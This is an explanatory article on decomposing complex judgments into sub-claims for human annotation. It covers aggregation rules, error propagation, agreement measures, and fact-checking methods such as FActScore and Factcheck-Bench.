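# Splitting complex judgments into smaller checks for human annotators

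## How a judgment is split, answered in parts and put back together

Annotation means attaching human judgments to texts, images or other items, usually to train or evaluate a model. The simplest kind asks for a holistic judgment, which is one verdict or rating for the whole item, such as whether an answer is accurate or how good a summary is on a scale of one to five. Alternatively, someone splits the item into smaller statements or criteria, annotators answer a question about each, and a fixed rule combines their answers into a verdict on the whole. Fact-checkers work this way on politicians' claims, and so do lawyers who mark an answer against a list of points.

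Splitting a judgment is appealing partly because holistic ratings are less informative than they used to be. Heineman, Dou and Xu (2023) argue in *Thresh* that rating scales and pairwise comparison (asking which of two outputs is better, without scoring either) became less reliable once language models wrote about equally well, and that annotators should instead mark and classify particular stretches of text. Splitting also helps because a person who cannot judge a long argument may still be able to judge one step of it, and a failed part shows where the fault lies. However, correct verdicts on the parts may not add up to a correct verdict on the whole, and this causes most of the problems with the method.

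### Four steps and four choices

To check the sentence "The minister resigned because the report found fraud" in parts, someone first splits it into sub-claims, which are smaller statements that an annotator can judge separately. Here the sub-claims are "the minister resigned" and "the report found fraud." Some projects keep splitting until each sub-claim is an atomic fact, which contains only one piece of information. Others arrange sub-claims and their evidence in levels beneath the main claim, in a structure called a claim tree.

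Next, the splitter rewrites each sub-claim so that it can be understood on its own, a step called decontextualisation. For example, "the report found fraud" becomes "The audit office's March report on the housing fund found fraud", because nobody can check the claim without knowing which report it means. The splitter, or a search system, also attaches the documents relevant to the sub-claim. Annotators then judge each part, and an aggregation rule combines their answers into a verdict or score for the sentence.

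Projects that follow these steps can still differ greatly, depending mostly on who splits the judgment, what each annotator sees, which answers annotators can give, and which rule combines those answers.

An expert can write one list of parts and use it for every item of a kind. A rubric is such a list, made up of criteria that often have points attached. Alternatively, an annotator or a model can split each item separately. With a fixed list, all annotators answer the same questions, so their answers are comparable, but the list leaves out whatever its writer did not foresee. Separate splits fit each item better, but two annotators who split the same paragraph differently answer different questions. A project can also have one group of annotators select the passages and a second group label them.

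Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav (2022), in *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, accept that splitting a judgment in advance might reduce disagreement during annotation. But they object that a good split is hard to find for a complicated scheme, that the sources of disagreement often become clear only after annotation starts, and that the preconceptions of whoever designs the split can bias the data. They instead left the annotation process unchanged and split the annotations once the dataset was finished, which helps diagnose disagreement but cannot make the annotators' task easier.

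Annotators may see only the sub-claim, the full text with everyone else's verdicts beside it, or something in between. Showing less text reduces reading and keeps an annotator's impression of the whole from influencing their judgment of each part, but it can also leave out a sentence they need.

Annotators may answer each part with yes or no, a point on a scale, or free text. Many fact-checking schemes also allow "cannot tell", and the project then has to decide how to count that answer. If three of five parts pass, one fails and one gets "cannot tell", the share of passing parts is 60% if the total includes the unclear part and 75% if it doesn't.

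### Interaction

The two sub-claims above are a bad split because they leave out the causal claim in the original sentence. Suppose the minister did resign and the report did find fraud, but she left because of a heart condition and had written her letter before the report came out. Both sub-claims would pass even though the sentence is false, because no annotator was asked whether the report led her to resign.

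Interaction occurs when separate verdicts on the parts do not determine the verdict on the whole, or when the right verdict on one part depends on another part or on the context.

A third sub-claim, "the report's finding of fraud was the reason the minister resigned", restores the missing link. It also introduces the other kind of interaction, because it presupposes the first two. If the minister never resigned, an annotator who sees only the third sub-claim could reasonably answer either "no" or "does not apply", and one false event may count as two failures. The third sub-claim also contains most of the difficulty of the original sentence, because judging it requires evidence that the others do not, such as the letter, the dates and what colleagues said at the time.

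### What the record of a check contains

An annotation tool has to keep each sub-claim tied to its parent and to the evidence. An invented record for the third sub-claim could look like this:

```
{
  "parent_claim": "The minister resigned because the report found fraud.",
  "sub_claim": "The report's finding of fraud was the reason the minister resigned.",
  "evidence": {"document": "news-042", "start": 412, "end": 429,
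               "text": "citing ill health"},
  "label": "not supported",
  "annotator": "A2",
  "seconds": 41
}
```

The numbers 412 and 429 are the character positions where the quoted words begin and end in the document. The record has no verdict on the parent claim. The project computes that verdict from all the records, so it can change its aggregation rule later without going back to the annotators.

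Existing tools store much the same information under other names. In Label Studio, a general annotation program, HumanSignal's *Label Studio Task Format* gives each annotation fields for who made it and how many seconds it took. A "relation" entry can link two items by their identifiers, such as a sub-claim and the passage that supports it. The recorded time covers the whole task, so a project that puts five sub-claims on one screen gets one figure for all five, which is of little use for working out how long each check took.

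Thresh is a tool designed for this kind of work. It builds the annotation screen from one configuration file that describes the project's scheme. Annotators select passages in the source text, the generated text or both, then answer a tree of questions about each selection, in which one answer can open a follow-up question. In a scheme for simplified text, for example, an annotator marks a deletion, rates it, and then answers whether it introduced a grammatical error. The tree keeps large schemes usable, such as one Heineman and colleagues implemented with 35 categories of grammar error. The screen can also show the text before and after the passage, and an adjudicator, a separate person who settles disagreements, can view two or three annotators' work side by side.

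Development of Thresh seems to have stopped. The last change to its code repository was in October 2023, according to a November 2025 check by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The last release of its companion library on PyPI, the public store of Python packages, was in August 2023. The design is still worth studying, but a maintained tool would probably suit a long project better.

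Potato, a free platform that a project runs on its own server, is the more actively developed of the two. Its documentation had reached version 2.7.1 by October 2026 and covers rubric grids, questions that appear only after certain answers, links between passages, and ratings for each step of an AI agent's work. *Potato 2.0* (Jurgens, Chen and Iyer, 2026) counts 39 types of annotation task. The software also logs the time spent on each item in milliseconds and every change of answer, with the old and new values. This log shows who clicked through an item in under two seconds, which helps to tell careful annotators from fast ones afterwards. Planted questions with known answers also help, although Potato's *Behavioral Tracking and Analytics* describes the log as the only way to do this.

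According to Potato's *Export Formats*, the ordinary tables hold each annotator's own answers, and the adjudicator's final answers go into a separate export. Anyone who loads only the ordinary tables after adjudication gets the annotators' disagreements but not the adjudicator's decisions.

### Aggregation rules

For a judgment split into n parts, yᵢ is 1 if part i passes and 0 if it fails. Projects mostly combine these values using one of three rules.

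| Rule | Formula | Result when four of five parts pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | V = y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ | 0, so the whole fails |
| Share of parts supported | S = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | W = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ | with weights 5, 2, 1, 1, 1: from 5 to 9 points out of 10, depending on which part failed |

The weakest-link rule, under which the whole passes only if every part passes, suits a proof or a causal claim, where one false step invalidates the whole. It is a poor fit for a biography with forty independent facts, where the share of correct facts is more informative. But that share gives a wrong birth year the same weight as an invented criminal conviction. A weighted sum can correct this if someone is willing to justify the weights. Under the opposite of the weakest-link rule, the whole has a property if any part has it. Levi and colleagues used this rule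 when they counted a sentence as containing a plot if an annotator found at least one of three plot elements in it.

Another weakness of the share is that it depends on how the same sentence is split. If the report did find fraud but the minister never resigned, the two-part split gives 1/2, while the three-part split gives 1/3 if the annotator answers "no" to the causal question.

### How errors add up

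Suppose an item has five parts, all sound, and each check passes a sound part 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five parts pass with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the weakest-link rule rejects almost a quarter of sound items. The chance that a sound item passes falls to 60% with ten parts and 36% with twenty. This effect is called error propagation, because a mistake on one part carries over into the verdict on the whole. To pass 95% of sound five-part items, each check would have to pass about 99% of sound parts.

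One response is to relax the rule and let an item through when at least four of its five parts pass. Sound items then pass 98% of the time, but many more flawed items pass too. Suppose one part is false and its check catches the fault 80% of the time. The item gets through in about 16% of cases under the weakest-link rule (0.2 × 0.95⁴) and about 85% under the relaxed rule. The relaxed rule is therefore a very poor choice when a single false part ruins the item.

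Another response is to have three annotators judge each part and take the majority vote. A sound part then passes 99.3% of the time and a sound five-part item about 96% of the time. This requires fifteen judgments instead of five, and the calculation again assumes independent errors.

That assumption is often wrong. One annotator may judge all five parts under the same misunderstanding, or all five may rest on the same misleading document. Under the weakest-link rule, this kind of correlation makes sound items more likely to pass. A sound item passes 95% of the time if the five errors always occur together, and 75% of the time (1 − 5 × 0.05) if no two ever coincide. Every other pattern gives a pass rate between these two, so the 77% for independent errors is close to the worst case.

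Correlation between checks does harm when the item is flawed. If an item has two false parts and each slips past its check 20% of the time, independent checks miss both in 4% of cases, and fully correlated checks miss both in 20%. Repeating a check also loses its value, because when three annotators share a mistake, their majority vote is wrong. A mistake in the split is the extreme case because it affects every annotator. If the splitter drops the "because", even a hundred flawless annotators will pass the false sentence about the minister.

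### When majorities disagree with themselves

Assigning several annotators to each part creates a problem unrelated to error rates. Suppose three annotators judge two sub-claims, and the whole claim is true only if both sub-claims are.

| | Sub-claim 1 | Sub-claim 2 | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator B | yes | no | no |
| Annotator C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

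Each annotator is consistent, but the majority accepts both parts and rejects the whole that follows from them. More parts widen the gap between the votes on the parts and the vote on the whole. If three of five annotators each reject a different one of three sub-claims, the group accepts every sub-claim by four votes to one but rejects the whole by three to two.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges, where a majority may find that each element of a case holds while a majority also rules for the other side. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it and called it the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no voting procedure can always give complete and consistent results if it must accept every consistent set of individual judgments, give all voters equal standing, and apply the same rule to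 every proposition.

An annotation project has to choose whether to vote first or combine first. If it takes a vote on each part and then combines the results under the weakest-link rule, the item in the table passes. If it combines each annotator's answers under that rule and then takes a vote, the item fails. Which order is better depends on why B and C said no. If each made a mistake, voting on the parts corrects both. If B noticed a real fault that A and C overlooked, voting on the parts means B is outvoted and the fault is missed.

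A project that gives different parts to different people does not have this choice, because nobody has judged the whole set. It must vote part by part, and it cannot tell whether a dilemma arose. Projects that report an average share can mostly ignore the choice if they keep the fractions. In the table, the average is two thirds in either order, but it becomes 100% if each part is first rounded to a majority verdict.

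### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same answer. The raw percentage is misleadingly high for questions on which nearly everyone says "no" nearly all the time, so most coefficients correct for chance with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klein notes that the coefficients differ mainly in how they define pₑ. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, calculates it from how often each of them used each answer. Randolph's kappa assumes that chance would spread the answers evenly over the q options, so pₑ is 1/q, and 90% agreement on a yes-or-no question gives a kappa of 0.80. With more than two annotators, pₒ is the share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items.

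The choice of agreement coefficient can reverse a finding. Levi and colleagues analysed 2,209 sentences from news articles. Annotators agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a sentence contained a success and 89.6% of the time on whether it contained a complication, meaning a problem or source of tension. Complications were about three times as common as successes. Cohen's kappa is higher for complication (0.79 against 0.70), but Randolph's formula, applied to the same percentages, is higher for success (0.86 against 0.79). Comparing agreement between two projects therefore means little if they used different coefficients.

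Claims that splitting raises agreement need the same care. After annotation was finished, Levi and colleagues divided the task into two questions: whether a sentence contains a plot at all, and which elements it contains. Average agreement on the elements rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when they excluded every sentence on which the annotators had disagreed about the first question. Agreement on the first question was only 0.70. No one annotated the sentences again in two steps, so an actual split could produce a smaller gain or none.

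In the same dataset, the parts of the judgment may interact. Agreement on whether a sentence contained a resolution, an action that deals with a problem, was 0.65, but agreement on whether it contained only a resolution was 0.45. Levi and colleagues suspect that a resolution is harder to recognise without a complication before it or a success after it. In one of their examples, a speaker announces that his side will have to do things it has never done before; one annotator marked this as a resolution and the other marked nothing. Their explanation is a conjecture about one dataset, but the pattern is what one would expect if the right answer on a part sometimes depends on the surrounding text.

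## Checking model-written text one fact at a time

A biography is easier to check in parts than a news story with a plot, because a reader can look up most of its claims. The biographies that language models wrote in 2023 also needed to be split because they mixed correct details with invented ones, often within a single sentence. A yes-or-no verdict on a whole biography was nearly always "no", so developers learned very little from it.

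*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into atomic facts and reports the percentage that a trusted source supports. The systems the paper tested are long out of date, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same definition and assumptions.

### How FActScore turns a biography into a percentage

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across world regions and levels of fame. They asked three systems for a biography of each person: OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and Perplexity AI, which combined a language model with a search engine. They used simple rules to filter out the cases in which a system declined to answer.

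InstructGPT then split each sentence into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected its list. They split its facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model split too finely more often than too coarsely. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each, or 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Sentences, the unit some medical rating projects use, were therefore too coarse. A mixed sentence needs a "partly supported" label, and annotators can easily disagree about when to use it.

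A second group of annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour qualification test, gave each fact one of three labels. They used "Supported" when text in English Wikipedia showed that the fact was definitely correct, and they had to click on the sentence that showed it. "Not-supported" covered facts that Wikipedia contradicted or did not mention. "Irrelevant" was for facts that did not belong in the biography, whether or not they were true. The annotators also edited the text to remove its errors.

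A biography's score is the share of its facts labeled Supported, and a system's FActScore is the average score of the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI 71.5%.

The definition rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come fairly close to meeting all three. Even there, a fact marked "not supported" may still be true. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people and found support for three.

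The score also doesn't measure omissions. One biography of Mary I of England is nearly all correct but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A system can raise its score by writing less or by refusing difficult requests, as ChatGPT did 14% of the time. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

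### What the labels cost and how far annotators agreed

The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, and annotating one biography cost about $4. If all of that went to wages, each biography took 10 to 16 minutes, or 17 to 28 seconds per fact. That speed is plausible because most of the evidence was on one Wikipedia page. Each task also contained three biographies of the same person, one from each system, which Min and colleagues found saved time.

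Having people check the 6,500 biographies in a later comparison would still have cost $26,000, so Min and colleagues used models instead. On ChatGPT's biographies, a checker built on ChatGPT was better at spotting individual unsupported facts than one built on the small LLaMA model. Its F1, which combines the share of unsupported facts a checker finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 80, against 71 for the LLaMA checker. Yet its estimate of the overall percentage of supported facts was off by 6.8 points, while the LLaMA checker's was off by only 0.4. Most of the ChatGPT checker's mistakes were marking unsupported facts as "Supported", whereas the LLaMA checker's mistakes largely cancelled out. An accurate percentage is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are accurate, including when people do the checking.

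Two freelancers independently labelled a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from Perplexity AI. These percentages include chance agreement, which was higher for Perplexity AI because most of its facts were labelled Supported. Correcting for chance, estimated from the published shares of each label, gives kappas of about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73 respectively, a steeper fall than in the raw percentages. This estimate assumes that the doubly labelled tenth had the same mix of labels as the rest.

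About 70% of the disagreements that Min and colleagues analysed concerned facts that were open to debate, and 21% were plain mistakes. One debatable fact was whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. His Wikipedia page has "inventor" in its title, but Wikipedia also notes that someone else had invented a metal detector decades before his patent. The assumption that a source either clearly supports a fact or clearly doesn't can therefore fail even for biographies.

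### Facts that depend on other facts

Annotators mostly use the Irrelevant label when one fact's relevance depends on another fact. A sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia says she appeared in three television shows, but according to Wikipedia she appeared in only one of them. Annotators marked "She has appeared in Maalaala Mo Kaya" as Not-supported and the next fact, "Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show", as Irrelevant. The second fact is true, but it doesn't belong in her biography because she was not in the show.

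Four of that sentence's eight facts are Supported, two are Not-supported and two are Irrelevant. Its score is 50% if Irrelevant facts count in the total and 67% if they don't. The published scores match the published label shares only if Irrelevant facts count, so each wrong show lowers the score twice. Leaving out Irrelevant facts would raise InstructGPT's score to about 49%, ChatGPT's to 65% and Perplexity AI's to 85%. Perplexity AI's score would rise most, partly because it often copied in search results unrelated to the person.

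Other labels depended on context too. According to the instructions, if a text has Marie Curie winning the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while at Sorbonne University, the fact "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" passes only if she was there when she won. When one fact extended another, annotators judged only the extension. Suppose a man won an Academy Award in 2013, but a text has him winning a Grammy that year. "He won the Grammy Award" fails, but "He won the Grammy Award in 2013" passes because the year is right. Anyone who uses the second label from the dataset without the first will wrongly conclude that he won a Grammy.

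The automated version of FActScore checks each fact alone and answers only true or false. It therefore measures something slightly different from the human version, in which annotators could use their verdict on one fact to decide the next.

### The three screens of Factcheck-Bench

FActScore relied on Wikipedia, which kept its checks cheap but ruled out many questions people ask chatbots. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) built an annotation tool for open questions and used the whole web as the source. They recorded the result of every stage of checking, so a developer could trace a wrong verdict to the stage that caused it.

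In an early trial without the tool, annotators searched by hand and typed their results into a file. A 120-word answer took about an hour and a half, and a 400-word answer took more than four hours. The tool divides the work into three screens:

1. The annotator sees the sub-claims that ChatGPT proposed for each sentence, corrects the split, and replaces pronouns and vague references with names. The annotator also marks which sub-claims are worth checking, leaving out opinions and obvious common knowledge.
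2. A search program has by now attached about five web passages to each sub-claim. The annotator marks each passage as completely supporting, partially supporting, refuting or irrelevant, then decides whether the sub-claim is true, false or undecidable on the evidence. If the passages are not enough, the annotator searches the web. False sub-claims get the smallest edit that makes them true.
3. The annotator merges the true and corrected sub-claims into one text, along with any statements that needed no checking, and removes repetition.

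With the tool, annotators took 15 to 30 minutes to check an answer of 50 to 150 words. The comparison with the early trial is rough, but the tool clearly saves a lot of time. Much of the remaining work is finding evidence. Annotators judged 2,057 of the 3,305 retrieved passages irrelevant and had to search manually for evidence on a third of the sub-claims.

Ten annotators, ranging from master's students to professors, worked in pairs. Partners completed each stage separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. A third person joined for the evidence stage, and the team discarded examples that stayed in dispute. Each pair settled one stage before starting the next, so both partners checked the same sub-claims. This prevents a disagreement about how to split the text from reappearing as a disagreement about truth. The process is also labor-intensive, and the consensus labels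 do not show how hard it was to reach agreement. In the early trial, Wang and colleagues had found high agreement difficult to achieve, especially on splitting the text, collecting evidence and judging that evidence.

The finished dataset has 94 answers with 661 sub-claims worth checking. The annotators judged 159 of these false and could not decide 30.

Their guidelines include two limits on splitting. Annotators should not split claims too finely, so "Capitol Hill riots happened on January 6, 2021" does not become one claim about the year and another about the day. They should also keep pieces together when the pieces depend strongly on each other and they would expect a single passage of evidence to contain both.

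Another of their examples shows how hard the second limit is to apply. The sentence calls Canada a constitutional monarchy and adds that, "as such, it does not have a king". An annotator could keep this as one claim or split it into two. Splitting it drops "as such" and so loses the faulty inference, since a constitutional monarchy can have a king.

### One sentence, several scores

Factcheck-Bench splits its text into about 10 sub-claims per 100 words, while FActScore splits ChatGPT's biographies into about 22 facts per 100 words. The texts differ, but the splitting rules probably explain part of the gap, and a percentage score depends directly on those rules.

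Suppose a model writes that Dr Novak "was born in Prague on 3 May 1950 and won the Turing Award", and only the award is wrong. If the birth counts as one fact and the award as another, the sentence scores 50%. If the city, day and year of birth count as separate facts, three of the four facts are correct and the same sentence scores 75%. In general, if the true material is split into k facts and the false material into m, the score is k/(k + m), so a splitter can move the score almost anywhere between 0 and 1 without any change in the text.

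Nested facts have the same effect. Min and colleagues' instructions to InstructGPT included a worked example that splits "In 1963, Collins became one of the third group of astronauts selected by NASA" into five facts. The first is that Collins became an astronaut. Each of the other four repeats the one before it and adds a detail: that he belonged to the third group, that someone selected the group, that NASA did the selecting, and that this happened in 1963.

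If the year were wrong, four of the five facts would pass, for a score of 80%. With only two facts, the selection and its date, the score would be 50%. But if he had never become an astronaut, all five would fail, so one basic mistake would count five times.

Automatic splitters differ widely in how many sub-claims they produce. On the test data in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), the FActScore method produced 22.9 sub-claims on average, the paper's own splitter 8.1, and a third system, DyDecomp, 1.7. Two projects that report "share of facts supported" with different splitters are therefore not reporting the same quantity.

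The weakest-link rule avoids the counting problem, but an error in a single check is more likely to make the verdict wrong as the number of sub-claims grows. If the checks are independent and each passes 95% of sound sub-claims, a sound text passes 90% of the time with two sub-claims, 66% with eight and 31% with twenty-three. Magomere and colleagues' splitter also led to the best final verdicts, with an average F1 of 71.8 out of 100, against about 66 for each of the other two. This fits the idea that too few and too many sub-claims both do harm, although the three methods differ in much more than the number of sub-claims.

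### Testing the split itself

If the split affects the score this much, someone should check the sub-claims before anyone checks the facts. Mitra, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactLens*, propose tests that give each sub-claim, or the whole list, a rating of low, medium or high. The main ones are these:

| Test | What it asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | Does the sub-claim state only one relation? | One sub-claim gives both the date and the place of the International Olympic Committee's founding |
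| Sufficiency | Is it clear without the original text? | "The school's nickname is Bearcats", with no school named |
| Fabrication | Does it add or correct anything? | The original calls Sydney the capital of Australia, but the sub-claim makes it the capital of New South Wales |
| Coverage | Does the list contain everything the original asserts? | The list has a student's university but omits its nickname, which the original gave |
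| Redundancy | Does the list repeat itself? | One error appears three times, so a mostly correct text looks mostly wrong |

Fabrication is the most dangerous of these because it can hide the error the check is meant to find. The Sydney sub-claim is true, so an annotator who sees only that will pass a false sentence. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives a similar example in which a splitter silently corrects a man's date of birth, so the model that wrote the wrong date gets credit for the right one.

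A splitter can also make a true sentence look false. In the worked example about Collins, the original sentence describes him as the back-up Command Module Pilot for Gemini 7, but the list includes "He served as the Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission." The splitter dropped the word "back-up," so a careful annotator would mark as false a claim that wasn't in the original sentence.

People and software agree on some of these tests much more than on others. Mitra and colleagues compared human ratings with two automatic scorers, one using a language model and one using statistics, on a set of sub-claims with deliberate faults. The better scorer for each test had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.61 for coverage, 0.58 for atomicity, 0.56 for redundancy, 0.34 for fabrication and only 0.14 for sufficiency, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They suggest that sufficiency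 is hard to score because it depends on the context and the evidence. These figures don't measure how often two people would agree with each other.

As splitters, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both averaged 2.85 out of 3 for sufficiency on 733 complex claims, and less than 1.9 for atomicity. The atomicity result is reasonably credible, but the sufficiency result is poor evidence that splitting preserved context, because it comes from a scorer whose ratings barely track human judgment.

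Huang reduces the tests to three quantities that a trained language model computes. Completeness is the probability that the sub-claims, taken together, support the original. Correctness is the share of sub-claims that the original supports. The third, semantic entropy, measures variety. The software puts sub-claims in the same cluster if one follows from the other, then computes

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C),

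where P(C) is the share of sub-claims in cluster C. Using natural logarithms, four distinct sub-claims give H = 1.39. If two of the four overlap, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and H falls to 1.04.

Completeness, correctness and entropy are all necessary because each is easy to satisfy alone. A splitter that returns the original text unsplit has high completeness and correctness but zero entropy, while one that produces unrelated statements has high entropy but fails the other two. But entropy also rises as a splitter cuts the text into more pieces, so it doesn't guard against dividing Dr Novak's birthday into a day and a year.

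Magomere and colleagues add that the right size for a sub-claim depends on who or what will check it. They also require each sub-claim to be checkable, follow from the original claim and make sense on its own, and the full list to cover every checkable fact. Their checker is a model, but the point about size probably applies to people too. An expert may be able to check a compound claim quickly, while a newcomer may need it split into parts.

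### Restoring lost context

Decontextualisation, the usual remedy for low sufficiency, is simple for pronouns. For example, "It does not have a king" becomes "Canada does not have a king." Other references take more thought. Wang and colleagues discuss the claim that Queen Elizabeth II "is also the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms", taken from an answer about Canada. A rewriter can change this to "16 Commonwealth realms, including Canada" or "15 Commonwealth realms other than Canada", but must first notice that "other" refers to Canada.

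In 2024, Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett used the term "molecular facts" for sub-claims with enough context to stand alone. Magomere and colleagues' test of decontextualisation, taken from that work, requires a sub-claim to name its entities and resolve its pronouns.

Adding context to a sub-claim can introduce errors. In the earlier example, "the report found fraud" became a claim about the audit office's March report on the housing fund. If the report came out in April, an annotator may mark the sub-claim false because of a month that wasn't in the original sentence.

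Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, deal with this by showing annotators two versions of each claim, one taken from the sentence alone and one with context added from elsewhere in the article. Annotators can then see which words the splitter inserted and avoid blaming the author for them. This safeguard seems easy to add to most annotation tools.

It does not make the judgments easy, though. In a pilot, three of the paper's authors rated 160 sub-claims from −1 (refuted) to 1 (supported), with two ratings per sub-claim. Their agreement was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and suits rating scales. The pilot used one interface, so it cannot show whether seeing both versions helped.

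After the pilot, Walden and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate sub-claims from nearly 1,500 Wikipedia articles about people. It rated about 27% of the sub-claims checked in the body of the articles as having no support in their publicly accessible cited sources. Many of those articles rely heavily on books or paywalled pages, so the information may well be right. But FActScore treats Wikipedia as the standard of truth, and readers often cannot verify its articles from the linked sources.

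### True facts about the wrong person

Decontextualised facts can all be true and still form a false text when recombined. One answer in Factcheck-Bench names William O. Douglas as the oldest justice on the US Supreme Court in 1980, although he had retired in 1975. The correct answer is William J. Brennan Jr. Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the faulty answer with an accurate list of corrected facts and asked it to repair the text. It put Brennan's name in the first sentence but left the second almost unchanged, so Douglas's birth date of October 1898 and his years on the court, 1939 to 1975, were now attached to a "he" that referred to Brennan.

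The human annotator, by contrast, kept only a corrected first sentence. Douglas's dates were true but irrelevant to an answer about Brennan. Judging each fact separately could not have led to that decision.

A careful splitter would catch ChatGPT's mistake by rewriting "he" as "William J. Brennan Jr." Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, study the harder case in which the name is ambiguous. An invented example shows the problem. One Maria Silva is a chemist born in Porto in 1950, and another is a novelist who won a national prize in 1998. A model writes:

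> Maria Silva is a chemist. She was born in Porto in 1950. In 1998 she won a national prize for her novel.

Decontextualisation turns the last sentence into "Maria Silva won a national prize for her novel in 1998", and an annotator finds a page that confirms it. All three facts pass and the biography scores 100%, even though the person it describes never existed. The rewriting was correct but didn't help, because both women have the same name.

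Chiang and Lee found that strong open models of the time, such as Llama-chat, wrote paragraphs of this kind. FActScore overestimated the accuracy of these paragraphs, as did citation recall, which counts how many statements are supported by the sources they cite. Chiang and Lee proposed D-FActScore, a version of FActScore for texts with ambiguous names. Four widely used open models scored over 10% lower on it than on FActScore.

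Human annotators can sometimes notice when a biography mixes up two people, because they see the pages the evidence comes from. In FActScore, they labelled four facts about the actor William Estes as Irrelevant in a biography of John Estes. But about 5% of the disagreements between annotators came from confusing two people, such as Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso.

An annotation screen could require the annotator to choose one person before checking any facts. A fact would then pass only if the evidence was about that person. For Maria Silva, 2/3 of the facts would pass if the annotator chose the chemist, and 1/3 if they chose the novelist. Either score would show that the biography is false, but the project would still need a rule for choosing the person when the request does not make it clear.

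### True facts in a misleading order

A text can also give a false impression even if every statement in it is true and about the right person. Suppose Anna lost her job in a round of layoffs and quarrelled with her manager a week later over a borrowed book. A summary reads: "Anna quarrels with her manager. Anna loses her job." Both sentences are true, but most readers will conclude that she lost her job because of the quarrel.

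*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents MontageLie, a benchmark built from this kind of deception. Its sources and summaries come from two existing collections, one of television series transcripts with human-written recaps and the other of literary texts with long summaries. The original summary serves as the correct text. GPT-4o-mini then writes a "montage-style lie", in which each claim is correct but the story as a whole is not, and a final step paraphrases the text. Stories suit this purpose because their meaning depends heavily on the order of events and what caused them.

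A list of atomic facts can be complete by ordinary standards and still miss this failure. In the minister example, the splitter dropped the word "because", but Anna's summary has no such word. Readers infer the cause from the order of the sentences.

One possible repair is to add sub-claims about order, such as "the quarrel came before the job loss". If a summary presents n events as a sequence, n − 1 such checks are enough, because if every neighbouring pair is in the right order, the whole sequence is too. Ten events need nine extra checks, while comparing every pair would take 45. But these checks catch only events that are out of sequence. If the quarrel did come first but had nothing to do with the layoffs, the order is correct and the summary still misleads. To catch that, an annotator who has read both the source and the summary must answer a holistic question, such as what a reader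 would conclude about why Anna lost her job.

Existing projects mostly avoid such texts. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit human writing that contains intentional or implicit deception. Wang and colleagues say their approach cannot check whether the steps of a procedure, such as a recipe, are in the right order. During annotation, they removed 16 examples, seven of which involved procedures, from their dataset. The published results therefore come from material where this kind of interaction is rarer than in ordinary answers.

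### Splitting against a matched holistic check

Even where interaction is rare, some of the benefit of splitting might come from more detailed instructions. A prompt for checking facts one by one is usually more detailed than "is this answer supported?", and that alone could improve the verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, controls for this by comparing four methods with the same inputs, the same judge and equally detailed instructions. The judges are language models, not people. Each receives a question's reference answer and a candidate answer, then chooses one of three labels for how well the reference supports the candidate.

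Zhang tested four ways to judge a candidate answer. The first splits the candidate into atomic claims. The second gives a holistic judgment from a matched rubric. The third splits the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each part, and the fourth splits both the candidate and the reference. The test used 400 items from each of three datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need answers covering several readings; and QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers.

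On ASQA and QAMPARI, the holistic judgment was more accurate than splitting the candidate answer for every judge, and it required less text to be processed. This is probably because these labels depend on completeness. Suppose a question asks for a director's four films and the answer correctly names two. Splitting the answer produces two true claims, so checking them doesn't reveal that two films are missing. Splitting the reference produces an item for each of the four films, and the two missing ones fail the check. On ASQA, splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than the holistic judgment and used 28–29% more tokens (the word fragments that models process). On QAMPARI, its accuracy was close to that of the holistic judgment, which was already high, but it used 63–69% more tokens.

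On TruthfulQA, by contrast, splitting the candidate answer was competitive with the holistic judgment, and significantly better for two of the judges. This makes sense for questions about misconceptions, where a faulty answer is more likely to include a false statement than to leave something out.

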